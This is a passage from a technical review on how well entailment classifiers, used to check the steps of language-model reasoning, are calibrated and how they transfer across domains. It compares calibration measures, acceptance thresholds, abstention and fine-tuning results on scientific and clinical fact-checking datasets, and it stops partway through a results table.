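Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, argue that useless confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error (ECE). They tested a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and extracting an answer. On questions like those it had trained on, temperature scaling cut its ECE from 27.1 to 4.0, but mostly by moving all its confidence scores towards its accuracy, which was only about a third. In a related test, giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on earlier questions, achieved an ECE of 2.0, the lowest of any method.

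Their alternative, MacroCE, averages the error on right answers and the error on wrong ones:

MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − confidence) on right answers + average confidence on wrong answers]

Rearranging the formula shows what it measures:

MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (average confidence on right answers − average confidence on wrong answers)]

MacroCE depends only on the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. A classifier that always gives the same score has no gap, so its MacroCE is 50%. Scaling lowered the system's MacroCE from 43.6% to 42.5%, so the gap grew from about 13 points to 15, while ECE fell by 85%.

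A MacroCE of that size would be a problem for a step verifier, because a threshold can only work if sound steps tend to score higher than faulty ones. However, exaggerated scores can improve MacroCE. Changing every 0.6 to 1 and every 0.4 to 0, for example, would widen the gap between sound and faulty steps in most cases. Si and colleagues propose a similar method, which gives an answer a confidence of 1 if enough of five versions of the model, saved at different points in training, agree on it, and 0 otherwise. The method had a MacroCE of 31.7 and an ECE of 33.1.

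Both the scaled score and the agreement score seem to help people. Si and colleagues asked 20 annotators, five for each condition, to judge whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. The annotators' F1 was 0.46 without a confidence score, 0.48 with the raw score, 0.54 with the scaled score and 0.58 with the agreement score. Scaling helped a little even though MacroCE hardly changed, perhaps because a reader who sees 0.35 knows to be careful. A program that compares the same score with a fixed threshold benefits less.

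Si and colleagues also fitted a temperature on a sample where the system was right 90% of the time and applied it to one where it was right 10% of the time. The resulting scores were badly wrong. That drop is extreme, but an SNLI-trained classifier also becomes less accurate outside its training data, going from about 90% on SNLI to far less on a clinical note.

### Evidence from technical text

The calibration figures above for NLI all come from SNLI and MultiNLI, which include captions, fiction and telephone calls. Studies of related tasks give some idea of how confidence scores behave on technical material, but none of them tests an entailment classifier on reasoning steps.

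*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses AUROC to evaluate the confidence scores of models that find names and similar items in financial text. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. For a BERT-style encoder, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. The scores had lost most of their power to pick out errors, and temperature scaling would not restore it. A generative language model did worse on familiar text (0.801) but better on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721).

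That study also asked the generative model the same question several times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. On new text, the highest scores were unreliable because the model was consistently wrong about some items. A step verifier most needs to be right when its score is high, so agreement among repeated answers is not a safe substitute for labels.

*MVC-Bench* (2026) tested seven calibration methods on eight models that interpret medical images. The methods' ranking by ECE on familiar images was a poor guide to their ranking on images from other sources, and for most models that interpret retinal images the two rankings were almost unrelated or negatively related. A developer who picks a calibration method because it did best on MultiNLI takes a similar risk. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) similarly reports that separate models trained to estimate a language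 model's confidence in its own answers improved calibration on familiar questions, but not consistently on code and factual questions.

A model can also be well calibrated when its accuracy is poor. In *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking study, the language model Qwen3-8B labelled only 61.5% of FEVER claims correctly but had an expected calibration error of about 5 points.

### Why one threshold does not fit every dataset

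If scores are calibrated, the right acceptance threshold follows from the cost of each mistake. Suppose accepting a faulty step costs *F* and rejecting a sound one costs *S*. Accepting a step with probability *p* of being sound has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it costs p × S, so one should accept when

p > F / (F + S)

If accepting a faulty step in a treatment plan is nine times as bad as needlessly rejecting a sound one, the threshold for accepting a step is a 0.9 probability that it is sound. Now suppose that clinical steps scoring just above 0.9 are sound only 75% of the time. Accepting 100 of them does 25 × 9 = 225 units of harm, while rejecting them would do 75. The threshold is still correct in this example, but the scores overstate how likely the steps are to be sound.

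The classifier can also score sound steps too low. A valid step that relies on unstated medical knowledge may get a low entailment probability because the classifier learned to label such pairs neutral. The best threshold also shifts when the share of faulty steps differs between datasets.

An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose a classifier scores 100 sound and 100 faulty steps from each of two sources, with these results in percent:

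| Threshold | Everyday: sound accepted | Everyday: faulty accepted | Everyday: balanced accuracy | Clinical: sound accepted | Clinical: faulty accepted | Clinical: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 5 | 82.5 | 25 | 3 | 61.0 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | **90.0** | 45 | 8 | 68.5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 25 | 85.0 | 65 | 15 | **75.0** |
| 0.3 | 98 | 45 | 76.5 | 80 | 35 | 72.5 |

A developer who tunes the threshold on everyday pairs will choose 0.7, which gives 68.5% on the clinical steps, compared with 75.0% at 0.5. The best single threshold for both sets is 0.5, which averages 80.0%. Using a separate threshold for each averages 82.5%. The 2.5-point difference comes entirely from the everyday pairs, which drop from 90.0% to 85.0% when the threshold is shared.

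Even at its best threshold, the classifier is 15 points less accurate on the clinical steps, because the scores of sound and faulty steps overlap more there and no threshold can undo that. Brackin's privacy-policy pilot is a real example, in which many of the contradictions the classifier missed scored exactly 0. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 would have caught some of the others, but catching those that scored 0 would have meant flagging every pair.

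Retuning the threshold takes a small number of labelled steps from the new domain. With 100 sound and 100 faulty steps, a developer in this example could usually tell that a threshold of 0.5 is better than 0.7, but not that it is better than 0.3. If the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 matters, the relative harm of accepting a faulty step and rejecting a sound one is a better guide than a 2.5-point difference in a small sample.

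Developers reuse thresholds across subjects. In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, Vinod and Erk (2026) break each scientific claim into short facts and use MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter verifier, to estimate the probability that a document supports each fact. They count a fact as supported at 0.80 or above and as refuted at 0.25 or below. They use the same cut-offs for biomedical abstracts and climate claims, and list fixed thresholds as a limitation of the system. They describe the probabilities as calibrated, citing an earlier study of MiniCheck, but report no calibration error on their own test sets.

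The lower cut-off has a separate problem. A document that never mentions a fact gives it little support, so the verifier may well score the fact below 0.25. The system would then label the fact refuted when the right label is not enough information (NEI). Two of the three test sets contain only supported and refuted claims, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens.

### What abstention buys

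In *selective prediction*, a classifier answers when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) evaluates a system by the area under the curve of risk against coverage, which averages over all thresholds, and by the largest coverage it can reach at a chosen risk. The second measure is the practical one for a hospital or law firm, because it shows how much work the checker can take over at an error rate the institution will accept.

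Take the clinical steps in the invented example. With a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes 50 mistakes on 200 steps. Suppose it accepts steps scoring 0.7 or more, rejects those below 0.3, and passes the rest to an expert who always judges correctly:

| | Accepted | Passed to the expert | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Faulty steps | 8 | 27 | 65 |

The classifier answers 138 of the 200 steps, a coverage of 69%. It makes 28 mistakes on those 138, a risk of 20%, compared with 25% when it answers all 200. The expert reads the other 62 steps, and the total number of mistakes falls from 50 to 28.

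An expert who checked 62 steps at random would remove about 15 or 16 of the 50 mistakes. Checking the 62 uncertain steps removes 22, so the scores account for only about six or seven of the corrections. If sound and faulty steps had identical score distributions, using the scores would be no better than checking at random. The other 28 mistakes remain because they have confident scores, so the classifier doesn't abstain and no expert checks them.

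More elaborate confidence estimates don't seem to help much compared with the classifier's top probability, which needs no extra computation. Varshney and colleagues tested several of them using BERT on 17 datasets, including NLI, and none reliably beat the top probability. Some average repeated predictions, one trains with label smoothing, and others train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. For NLI, averaging repeated predictions reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) by only 0.28 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the improvement across methods shrank to about 0.08. On test sets designed to mislead classifiers, the second-model approach was worse than the top probability by 1.27.

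*Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (2024) reports more encouraging results, with its abstention rule sharply reducing RoBERTa's errors on four NLI benchmarks. Both findings can hold, because almost any rule reduces errors if the system abstains often enough, and Varshney's comparison is about which rule reduces them best.

Fact-checking systems have started to include the option to abstain. *R2VC* states that its verifier's score is not a calibrated probability, so it trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 10,000 examples from VitaminC to predict whether a verdict is correct. The system returns a verdict only if the verifier's score passes 0.55 and the predicted confidence is high enough. Its test sets, FEVER and VitaminC, both use claims about Wikipedia text, so the 10,000 examples closely resemble the claims it judges. A clinical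 checker would need to train its regression on clinical examples.

When a fact scores between 0.25 and 0.80, Vinod and Erk's system searches a short list of trusted medical and scientific sites, adds what it finds to the document, and runs the verifier again. On 300 biomedical claims, this raised F1 from 62.0 to 66.7. The method suits steps that are true but rest on a fact missing from the premise, because the search may supply that fact. It would help less with steps that draw a bad inference from complete evidence.

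### How errors build up over a chain

Small errors in a step's score become large errors in the verdict on a whole argument. Suppose a chain has ten steps and the classifier scores each at 0.95. If the scores are right and errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If steps with that score are really sound only 80% of the time, it is

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The developer believes the argument is more likely right than wrong, but about nine in ten such arguments contain a faulty step. A much smaller error in the score also matters. If the true rate is 0.88, about 7 points below the score, the chance that every step is correct falls to 28%. That gap is similar in size to BERT's ECE on MultiNLI.

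Errors within an argument are probably not independent. If the language model misreads an abbreviation in its second step, several later steps may be wrong for the same reason, and faults will then cluster in fewer arguments. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that all ten steps are sound is at most the chance that the weakest step is sound, and at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of being faulty. That gives a range of 0.50 to 0.95 for ten steps at 0.95, and 0 to 0.80 for ten steps at 0.80.

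Several of the systems described earlier use the lowest step score as the score of the chain, which is the upper limit on the probability that the whole argument is sound. If the lowest step score is 0.95, the chain scores 0.95 whether it has two steps or fifty. The minimum is a reasonable way to rank arguments of similar length, but it overstates the probability that the whole argument is sound unless the faults nearly always occur together.

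A developer who wants a 90% chance that a ten-step argument is sound needs each step to be sound about 99% of the time. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 82%. The lowest calibration error in the SNLI-to-MultiNLI experiments was 1.01 points, and even an error of that size in the highest scores could account for that drop.

Labels from the new domain can show whether the scores are badly off. If 100 expert-labelled steps have scores near 0.95 and only 80 turn out to be sound, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to rule out a true rate of 95%. For a classifier with two classes, a temperature of about 2.1 would bring the scores down from 0.95 to 0.80. Telling 98% from 99% is much harder, because measuring a rate of 98% to within one point either way takes about 750 labelled steps in that score range.

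If the classifier abstains on uncertain steps and covers 69% of them overall, as in the clinical example, only about 2% of ten-step arguments would have no uncertain steps, assuming the steps are independent. An expert would have to open nearly every argument, but would need to read only about three of its ten steps on average.

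## Does fine-tuning on labelled examples from the domain help?

Fine-tuning on labelled examples from the domain can make the classifier rank a sound step above a faulty one that had scored as high, which adjusting a threshold or a temperature cannot do. It usually helps a great deal on new examples from the same dataset, largely because the classifier learns what that dataset's annotators count as support. The gain often shrinks or disappears on another dataset from the same field, and sometimes it comes from a quirk in how researchers built the training examples.

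### Claims from a research assistant

SciHal, a 2025 competition run by the publisher Elsevier, tested whether systems can detect made-up claims in answers to research questions (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). The organisers collected over 50,000 questions that users had asked a live research assistant and kept 500, across engineering, environmental science, medicine, biology and computer science. For each question, the assistant retrieved 20 abstracts and wrote an answer. The organisers then split the answers into claims and paired each claim with the abstracts it cited. The labels are entailment, contradiction and "unverifiable", which corresponds to neutral.

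A language model wrote all the claims, and the organisers had a language model alter 75% of them to get enough errors of each kind, so most of the errors are deliberate. The altered claims may therefore contain clues to their labels, as the crowdworkers' false sentences did. Neither of the two teams described below reported how well a classifier does without the abstracts.

The test set is unusually hard because it contains only claims whose labels a subject expert and an automatic detector based on a language model disagreed on. The 2,092 claims on which they agreed went into the early training batches. A second expert relabelled each disputed claim, and a third settled any remaining dispute. Of these disputed claims, 1,500 became a later training batch and 1,000 became the test set.

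The winning entry came from Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, two successors to BERT, that already had training on general NLI data. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, took fourth place with a single fine-tuned DeBERTa. These scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the three classes in proportion to their size, on the 500 test claims used for the public ranking:

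| System | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Untuned DeBERTa's probabilities plus a text-similarity score, fed to a small trained classifier | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on the 2,092 undisputed claims | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on the 1,500 disputed claims | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa from Galimzianova and colleagues | 0.58 |
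| Majority vote of three fine-tuned models | 0.60 |

With 500 claims, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Schopf and colleagues also picked the three voting models by their scores on this ranking, which probably inflates the 0.60.

Training on the smaller batch of disputed claims, which resembled the test claims, gave a score of 0.57. The larger batch of undisputed claims gave 0.50, and the two together gave 0.56. How claims were selected affected the test score even more. Galimzianova and colleagues' DeBERTa scored 0.75 on 360 claims held back from the training set, but 0.58 on the test set. Both sets contained text from the same assistant and covered the same fields, but more than half of the training claims were undisputed.

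Used as a checker on the held-back claims, this DeBERTa would have accepted 79% of the supported claims and rejected 80% of the others, according to the published error counts. It would have accepted only 12% of the contradicted claims but 33% of the unverifiable ones. These figures would be worse on the disputed test claims.

Neither team ran a ready-made entailment classifier on SciHal without further training. The closest was the system that scored 0.34, about what guessing would get, but that score could be low because the small classifier on top made poor use of good probabilities. The SciHal results therefore show that fine-tuned small models beat the prompted models of the time, but not how much the fine-tuning helped.

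Schopf and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the prompted models' poor results. When they read through the data, they found very similar claims with different labels. A claim containing information missing from the abstract was sometimes labelled "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable". One claim said that antibiotics probably contaminate all water sources at harmful levels, while the cited papers covered only engineered aquatic environments. The experts labelled it a contradiction, although a MultiNLI worker could reasonably call it neutral. Prompted models followed the definitions they were given, while fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits. Learning those habits raises the score but makes a model less suitable for someone who wants the stricter definition.

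### Before and after on the same classifier

*ExpertQA* (2023) tests an entailment classifier before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that SciHal lacks. The test uses expert judgements of answers from language models. According to *AttributionBench* (2024), 484 experts in 32 fields wrote questions and then judged the answers to their own questions. *ExpertQA* follows the approach of *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), whose classifier closely resembles the T5 in the REVEAL experiments and also had SNLI and MultiNLI in its training data.

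Recall here is the share of supported claims that the classifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that the experts considered supported. All figures are percentages:

| How the answer came about | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 read Google results, then wrote | 74 | 98 | 86 | 87 |
| Bing Chat | 26 | 90 | 97 | 90 |
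| GPT-4 wrote, then a search found evidence | 17 | 95 | 87 | 77 |
| All systems | 38 | 91 | 88 | 82 |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier rejected more than six in ten claims that experts accepted. It rejected the claim that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of acidic water. The source said that adding alkalis such as baking soda does this, but didn't mention calcium carbonate, which an expert would know is an alkali. It also rejected a claim about signs of fetal death on an X-ray when two sources each supported half of it. Fine-tuning raised recall most for answers that GPT-4 wrote before anyone looked for evidence, probably because the claims in them share less wording with the source.

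Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.86, but this overstates the improvement because the classifier also became more lenient. For every 100 supported claims tested, the original classifier accepted about 5 unsupported ones, and the fine-tuned one accepted about 20. If a third of the claims are unsupported, roughly the share that *ExpertQA* reports for medicine and law, the rejection rate on unsupported claims fell from about 90% to about 60%. A checker that accepted every claim would then have an F1 of 0.80, not far below 0.86. Balanced F1 would rise from about 0.53 to 0.72, which is still a large gain.

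Lowering the original classifier's acceptance threshold would also have raised recall at the expense of precision. *ExpertQA* doesn't compare fine-tuning with this simpler change, so part of the gain may not require retraining. Both of *ExpertQA*'s data splits include every field in the training data, so the results apply to fields that already have labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning on SciFact

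SciFact is the most widely used set for checking scientific claims. Experts wrote its 1,409 mostly biomedical claims and paired them with abstracts that support them, refute them or provide no evidence. In *Scientific Claim Verification with Fine-Tuned NLI Models*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa on about 970 pairs of a claim and a full abstract. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.88 on 122 test pairs, against 0.81 for GPT-4 with a prompt.

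Training on so few examples can be erratic. Košprdić and colleagues stopped training once the validation score had not improved for a fixed number of rounds. RoBERTa scored 0.77 when the limit was four rounds, but with a limit of three it scored 0.53 and never predicted that an abstract contradicted a claim. DeBERTa was steadier, scoring 0.88 and 0.84 respectively.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests direct transfer to SciFact with a DeBERTa model trained on HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT responses with labelled fabrications. On 106 SciFact claims, the model had an AUROC of 0.515, so it could hardly tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Its F1 was 0.517, exactly what flagging all 106 claims would give.

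PubMedBERT, which learned its vocabulary from biomedical papers, had an AUROC of 0.808 after fine-tuning on SciFact. The margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so this is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Labels from the domain were not enough by themselves for a DeBERTa fine-tuned only on SciFact, which did much worse. Its accuracy was 60.4%, below the 65.1% it would have reached by calling every claim sound.

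### A shortcut in SciFact

The next experiment tests whether a classifier fine-tuned on one biomedical dataset works on another. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, used SciFact and HealthVer, a set of 14,330 pairs built from real health questions and research papers. Kumar took 1,008 training examples from each, trained models on one set at a time, and tested them on both. BioLinkBERT is a small biomedical encoder, and Mistral 7B is a general language model. The scores are F1 in percent:

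| Trained on | Tested on | BioLinkBERT, macro F1 | BioLinkBERT, NEI only | Mistral 7B, macro F1 | Mistral 7B, NEI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | SciFact | 87.5 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| HealthVer | SciFact | 53.3 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| HealthVer | HealthVer | 62.4 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 62.7 |
| SciFact | HealthVer | 31.5 | 0.3 | 44.4 | 20.1 |

The models scored perfectly on NEI because Kumar gave them the sentences that SciFact's annotators had marked as evidence, and NEI claims have none. A model could therefore learn to answer NEI whenever the evidence field was empty. In HealthVer, NEI claims come with relevant text that doesn't settle the question, and the SciFact-trained BioLinkBERT almost never identified them.

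Kumar argues that the shortcut must be the cause of the collapse, because a difference in domain would hurt transfer equally in both directions and the collapse is one-way. The claim about domain is doubtful, since BERT lost far more going from SNLI to MultiNLI than from MultiNLI to SNLI. The collapse is also less one-sided than it looks, because HealthVer is a harder test for every model. BioLinkBERT scores 34 points lower on SciFact when trained on HealthVer instead of SciFact, and 31 points lower on HealthVer when trained on SciFact instead of HealthVer. Mistral's losses are 19 and 21 points.

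The scores for each label are better evidence. On HealthVer's supported and refuted claims, BioLinkBERT's average F1 was 47 after training on SciFact, modestly below the 55 it reached after training on HealthVer. On NEI claims, it was 0.3 after training on SciFact and 76.6 after training on HealthVer. The collapse on HealthVer is therefore mostly a failure to recognise NEI, as expected if the model learned the shortcut. A shortcut in SciFact's NEI examples can't explain the loss in the other direction, where BioLinkBERT scored 21.9 on SciFact's refuted claims after training on HealthVer and 75.6 after training on SciFact.

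Kumar also cites a HealthVer-trained Mistral's score of 74.3 on SciFact's NEI claims as evidence of robust transfer. The evidence fields for those claims were still empty, so the score shows that Mistral could often detect missing evidence, which is easier than judging that the evidence provided is insufficient.

Košprdić and colleagues' results provide a check on the shortcut explanation, because their NEI claims came with full abstracts. Their DeBERTa's F1 still fell from 0.88 on SciFact to 0.44 on HealthVer, but it failed in the opposite way, by answering NEI far too often. It found 94% of HealthVer's NEI pairs but only 25% of the supported and 15% of the contradicted ones. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and averaged their F1 scores differently. It suggests that the way the examples are built determines which mistake a classifier makes on a new dataset,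 and that filling in the empty fields doesn't prevent a large drop in F1.

The shortcut also distorts the comparison with larger models. Mistral scored 88.4 on SciFact against 85.6 for a prompted GPT-4o, but its whole lead comes from the NEI class. GPT-4o did slightly better on supported claims and 9 points better on refuted ones. On HealthVer, where the shortcut isn't available, Mistral beat GPT-4o by 65.2 to 53.2. Most of that gain came from supported claims (71.1 against 39.7), as in *ExpertQA*, where fine-tuning also made a strict judge accept more.

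### Which "not enough information" examples to train on

Changing datasets changes many things at once. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, changed only one. They kept SciFact's supported and refuted examples comparable throughout and swapped the evidence attached to the NEI claims. They tried five kinds:

- a fixed marker meaning that there is no evidence
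- a passage on an unrelated subject
- sentences from a predictable place in a paper that don't contain the evidence
- near-misses found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, which share many words with the claim but don't settle it
- sentences from a cited paper other than the ones that bear on the claim

A DeBERTa model trained with the marker identified every NEI claim that carried the marker, with an F1 of 1.000. Its F1 was 0.000 on near-misses and on sentences from cited papers. RoBERTa and SciBERT had the same scores, as did all five training runs of each model.

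Automatically built examples can have the wrong label, so two annotators reviewed 250 of the harder ones. They found that 10.8% were not true NEI cases, because the evidence did settle the claim or was ambiguous. After removing those and the easy cases, and keeping claims from the training set out of the test, Qiu and colleagues had 54 examples. Each figure is the share that DeBERTa correctly labelled NEI:

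| NEI examples used in training | NEI claims found (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed marker | 0.0 |
| Predictable sentences | 0.0 |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6 |
| Sentences from cited papers | 67.9 |
| Near-misses | 69.1 |
| Mixture of the three easy kinds | 17.8 |
| Mixture of the two hard kinds | 77.0 |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5 |

This design is stronger than Kumar's because the subject and the labels stay the same and the claims come from one source, so the difference between 0% and 69% must come from the NEI evidence. The zero for the marker is unsurprising, since that DeBERTa was never trained on an NEI claim paired with real text. The result for unrelated passages is more informative, because that DeBERTa was trained on NEI claims with real text but could pick them out by subject alone, and it labelled 57% of the hard examples as supported.

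The 54 examples are enough to distinguish 0% from 69% but too few to rank the two hard kinds. The experiment also covers mainly SciFact, though Qiu and colleagues repeated the marker test on two Wikipedia datasets, and the score again fell from 1.000 to 0.000.

The unsupported steps that matter when checking reasoning are nearly always on topic. An AI medical assistant that draws an unjustified conclusion about a varicocele will still be writing about the varicocele. Pairing steps with premises from other cases would produce training examples whose premises are unrelated to the step, and DeBERTa learned very little from examples of that kind. It is better to pair a sound step with its own premises after removing one that it needs, though an expert should confirm that the remaining premises are insufficient.

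### Do fact-checking systems generalise?

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that SANCTUARY, the best system on SciFact, fell from a macro F1 of 0.70 there to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, a set of social-media posts about the climate, where random guessing scored 0.33. They conclude that a system's score in one domain is not a reason to trust it in a new one.

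The conclusion is sensible, but we can learn little about entailment classifiers from the drop. A fact-checking system has to find evidence before judging it, and SciFact has about 5,000 abstracts to search while ClimateCheck has 394,000. SANCTUARY's first five search results contained 65% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck, so on ClimateCheck the part that judges the evidence rarely had the right text. When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the annotated evidence instead of retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets.

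SciFact was also unfamiliar to SANCTUARY, which its developers built for AVeriTeC, a competition on real-world claims and web pages, where its macro F1 was 0.48. The fall from 0.70 to 0.31 is therefore between two unfamiliar domains. Usmanova and colleagues did fine-tune two smaller models, Longformer and DistilRoBERTa, but gave them only the claims. Both reached about 0.60 on ClimateCheck without any evidence, which suggests that the posts' wording alone reveals much about the label.

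In one study, a checker did transfer to another domain. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains a language model on FEVER's Wikipedia claims with a method meant to make its verdicts depend on the evidence. The model then labelled 89.4% of SciFact claims correctly, and 74.9% of the claims in Climate-FEVER, which also takes its evidence from Wikipedia. Its SciFact accuracy is about the same as that of models fine-tuned on SciFact itself, though the studies may have prepared the test claims differently. This fits the results of Qiu and colleagues, since a checker that relies on the evidence should be less likely to fail when the subject changes.

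### How many labels does it take?

Training on about 1,000 labelled examples can change a classifier's behaviour, but often doesn't make it good. BioLinkBERT scored 62.4 on HealthVer after training on 1,008 examples and 81.9 after training on 10,590. If every doubling of the training set helped equally, each would add almost 6 points, so 4,000 examples would give roughly 74. Two measurements can't show whether the gains are equal, and most learning curves flatten.

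Expert time is by far the largest cost of fine-tuning. Kumar paid about $0.35 to fine-tune each language model. The clinicians who made MedNLI each wrote nearly 600 pairs a week. At that pace, 1,000 pairs would take one clinician less than two weeks, and 10,600 would take about four months. Judging existing steps may be quicker than writing new sentences, but a 40-word clinical step with several claims could well take longer.

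Some of the labels must go into a test set. The 122 and 106 test examples in the SciFact studies leave margins of error of 6 points or more, too wide to show whether a second round of labelling helped. About 400 test steps would give a margin of 4 points for a classifier that is 80% accurate. Steps from the same argument should all go into either the training set or the test set, as Qiu and colleagues did with versions of the same claim. Otherwise, the classifier can score well by memorising the argument.

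It is less clear how much general NLI training reduces the number of labels needed. Schopf and colleagues credit their win to the 885,000 general pairs their DeBERTa had already been trained on. A fine-tuned Llama without that training scored 7 points lower, but it also differs from DeBERTa in many other ways. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* also reports better results from training on a general dataset before SciFact than from training on SciFact alone, though with only 106 test claims. On MedNLI, the older networks gained at most 2.4 points from earlier general training. For a fixed number of labelled pairs, drawing them from several fields within the domain seems to do little harm, since RoBERTa did as well when trained on a mixture of five computer-science fields as on the same number of pairs from the test field.

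### What the classifier loses

Fine-tuning changes the weights that store what the classifier learned before, so it can damage old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. None of the studies of SciHal, ExpertQA or SciFact retested its classifier on SNLI or MultiNLI after fine-tuning. Havaldar and colleagues did retest theirs after training on implied entailments, and performance fell by about a point at most.

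That loss may be small because their new examples were also everyday English and mostly agreed with the old labels. The loss could be much larger in a domain that defines "entails" differently. On MultiNLI, the RoBERTa trained only on MSciNLI scored more than 30 points below the one trained on MultiNLI itself. This gap gives a rough idea of how far a classifier's score could fall if the new training replaced everything it had learned, but it doesn't measure forgetting, because the first model had never seen MultiNLI.

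The largest loss was in Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that Qiu and colleagues also tested. With only a prompt, Qwen found 96% of the 54 hard NEI examples, partly because it answered NEI too often. After fine-tuning with the fixed marker, it found 1%. After fine-tuning on all five kinds of NEI example, it found 86% and also became much better at recognising refuted claims. So a model that handles insufficient evidence well can lose that ability if its training set is badly built, and testing it on matching examples, where it scored 1.000 in this case, won't reveal the loss.

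Developers can check for such losses easily, because SNLI and MultiNLI already have labelled test sets. They can also avoid overwriting the original classifier by using LoRA, as Qiu and Kumar both did. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Switching off the added weights restores the original model exactly, so a developer can keep one classifier with a separate set of added weights for medicine, law and each scientific field. The system then has to decide which set to use for each step, which is awkward for an argument about medical negligence, where one step may interpret a blood test and the next a statute.

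## Can generated or mixed-domain training data replace expert labels?

Several groups have had language models write or label the training examples to save expert time. This works well when the label follows from how someone built the example, or when the labeller can see the right answer. It seems to work much less well when the label depends on an expert's own standard for what counts as support.

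### New subjects with MultiNLI's labels

Hosseini and colleagues built a corpus of about 685,000 pairs covering kinds of text that SNLI and MultiNLI leave out. They made it in two stages, with a different language model for each.

In the first stage, FLAN-PaLM2 wrote the premises. Its prompt contained 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as news, Wikipedia and shopping reviews, each tagged with its domain and a length. The model then generated new domains and texts for them. It produced too many forum posts, so the researchers read about 1,000 samples and chose 38 domains by hand, including medical text, legal documents and scientific articles. They then had the model write short premises (21 words on average) and paragraphs (60 words), balanced across the domains.

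In the second stage, FLAN-PaLM 540B generated a hypothesis and a label for each premise. Prompting alone gave poor pairs, so Hosseini and colleagues first tuned the model on MultiNLI's training pairs. The tuned model reproduced MultiNLI's even balance of labels and presumably learned its standard for entailment too. A smaller generator with 3 billion parameters produced duller pairs, often copying part of the premise or adding a negation.

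Three of the researchers then labelled 500 of the pairs, and at least two of them agreed on 490. The generator's label matched the majority label on 80.4% of those 490 pairs. It matched on 89.5% of the 344 pairs where all three agreed, so it matched on only about 59% of the 146 pairs where just two agreed. With about 13 pairs per domain, the check is too small to show whether medical or legal labels are worse than the rest.

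To test the corpus, the researchers trained T5 models of three sizes on it and on existing corpora, then ran them on TRUE, a benchmark of eleven datasets that none of the models had seen. People had judged whether each text in these sets was consistent with its source. The scores are average AUROC in percent, where 50 is guessing:

| Training data | T5-small (60 million parameters) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
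|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three together | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Generated corpus | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training on the generated corpus beat the best single alternative by 6.9 points for the smallest model, 3.3 for the middle one and 2.0 for the largest. For the largest model, pooling the three older corpora did just as well. The gain is biggest for the small, cheap models that developers want as checkers, but model size matters more, since T5-small trained on the generated corpus still scored below T5-large trained on MultiNLI alone.

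TRUE consists of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the medical and legal premises help a classifier check medical and legal reasoning.

The corpus did not beat training data from the same source as the test. These are accuracies for T5-large, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on ANLI | Tested on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own corpus | 90.8 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
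| Generated corpus | 90.6 | 45.7 | 65.1 |
| Both | 91.0 | 63.7 | 96.8 |

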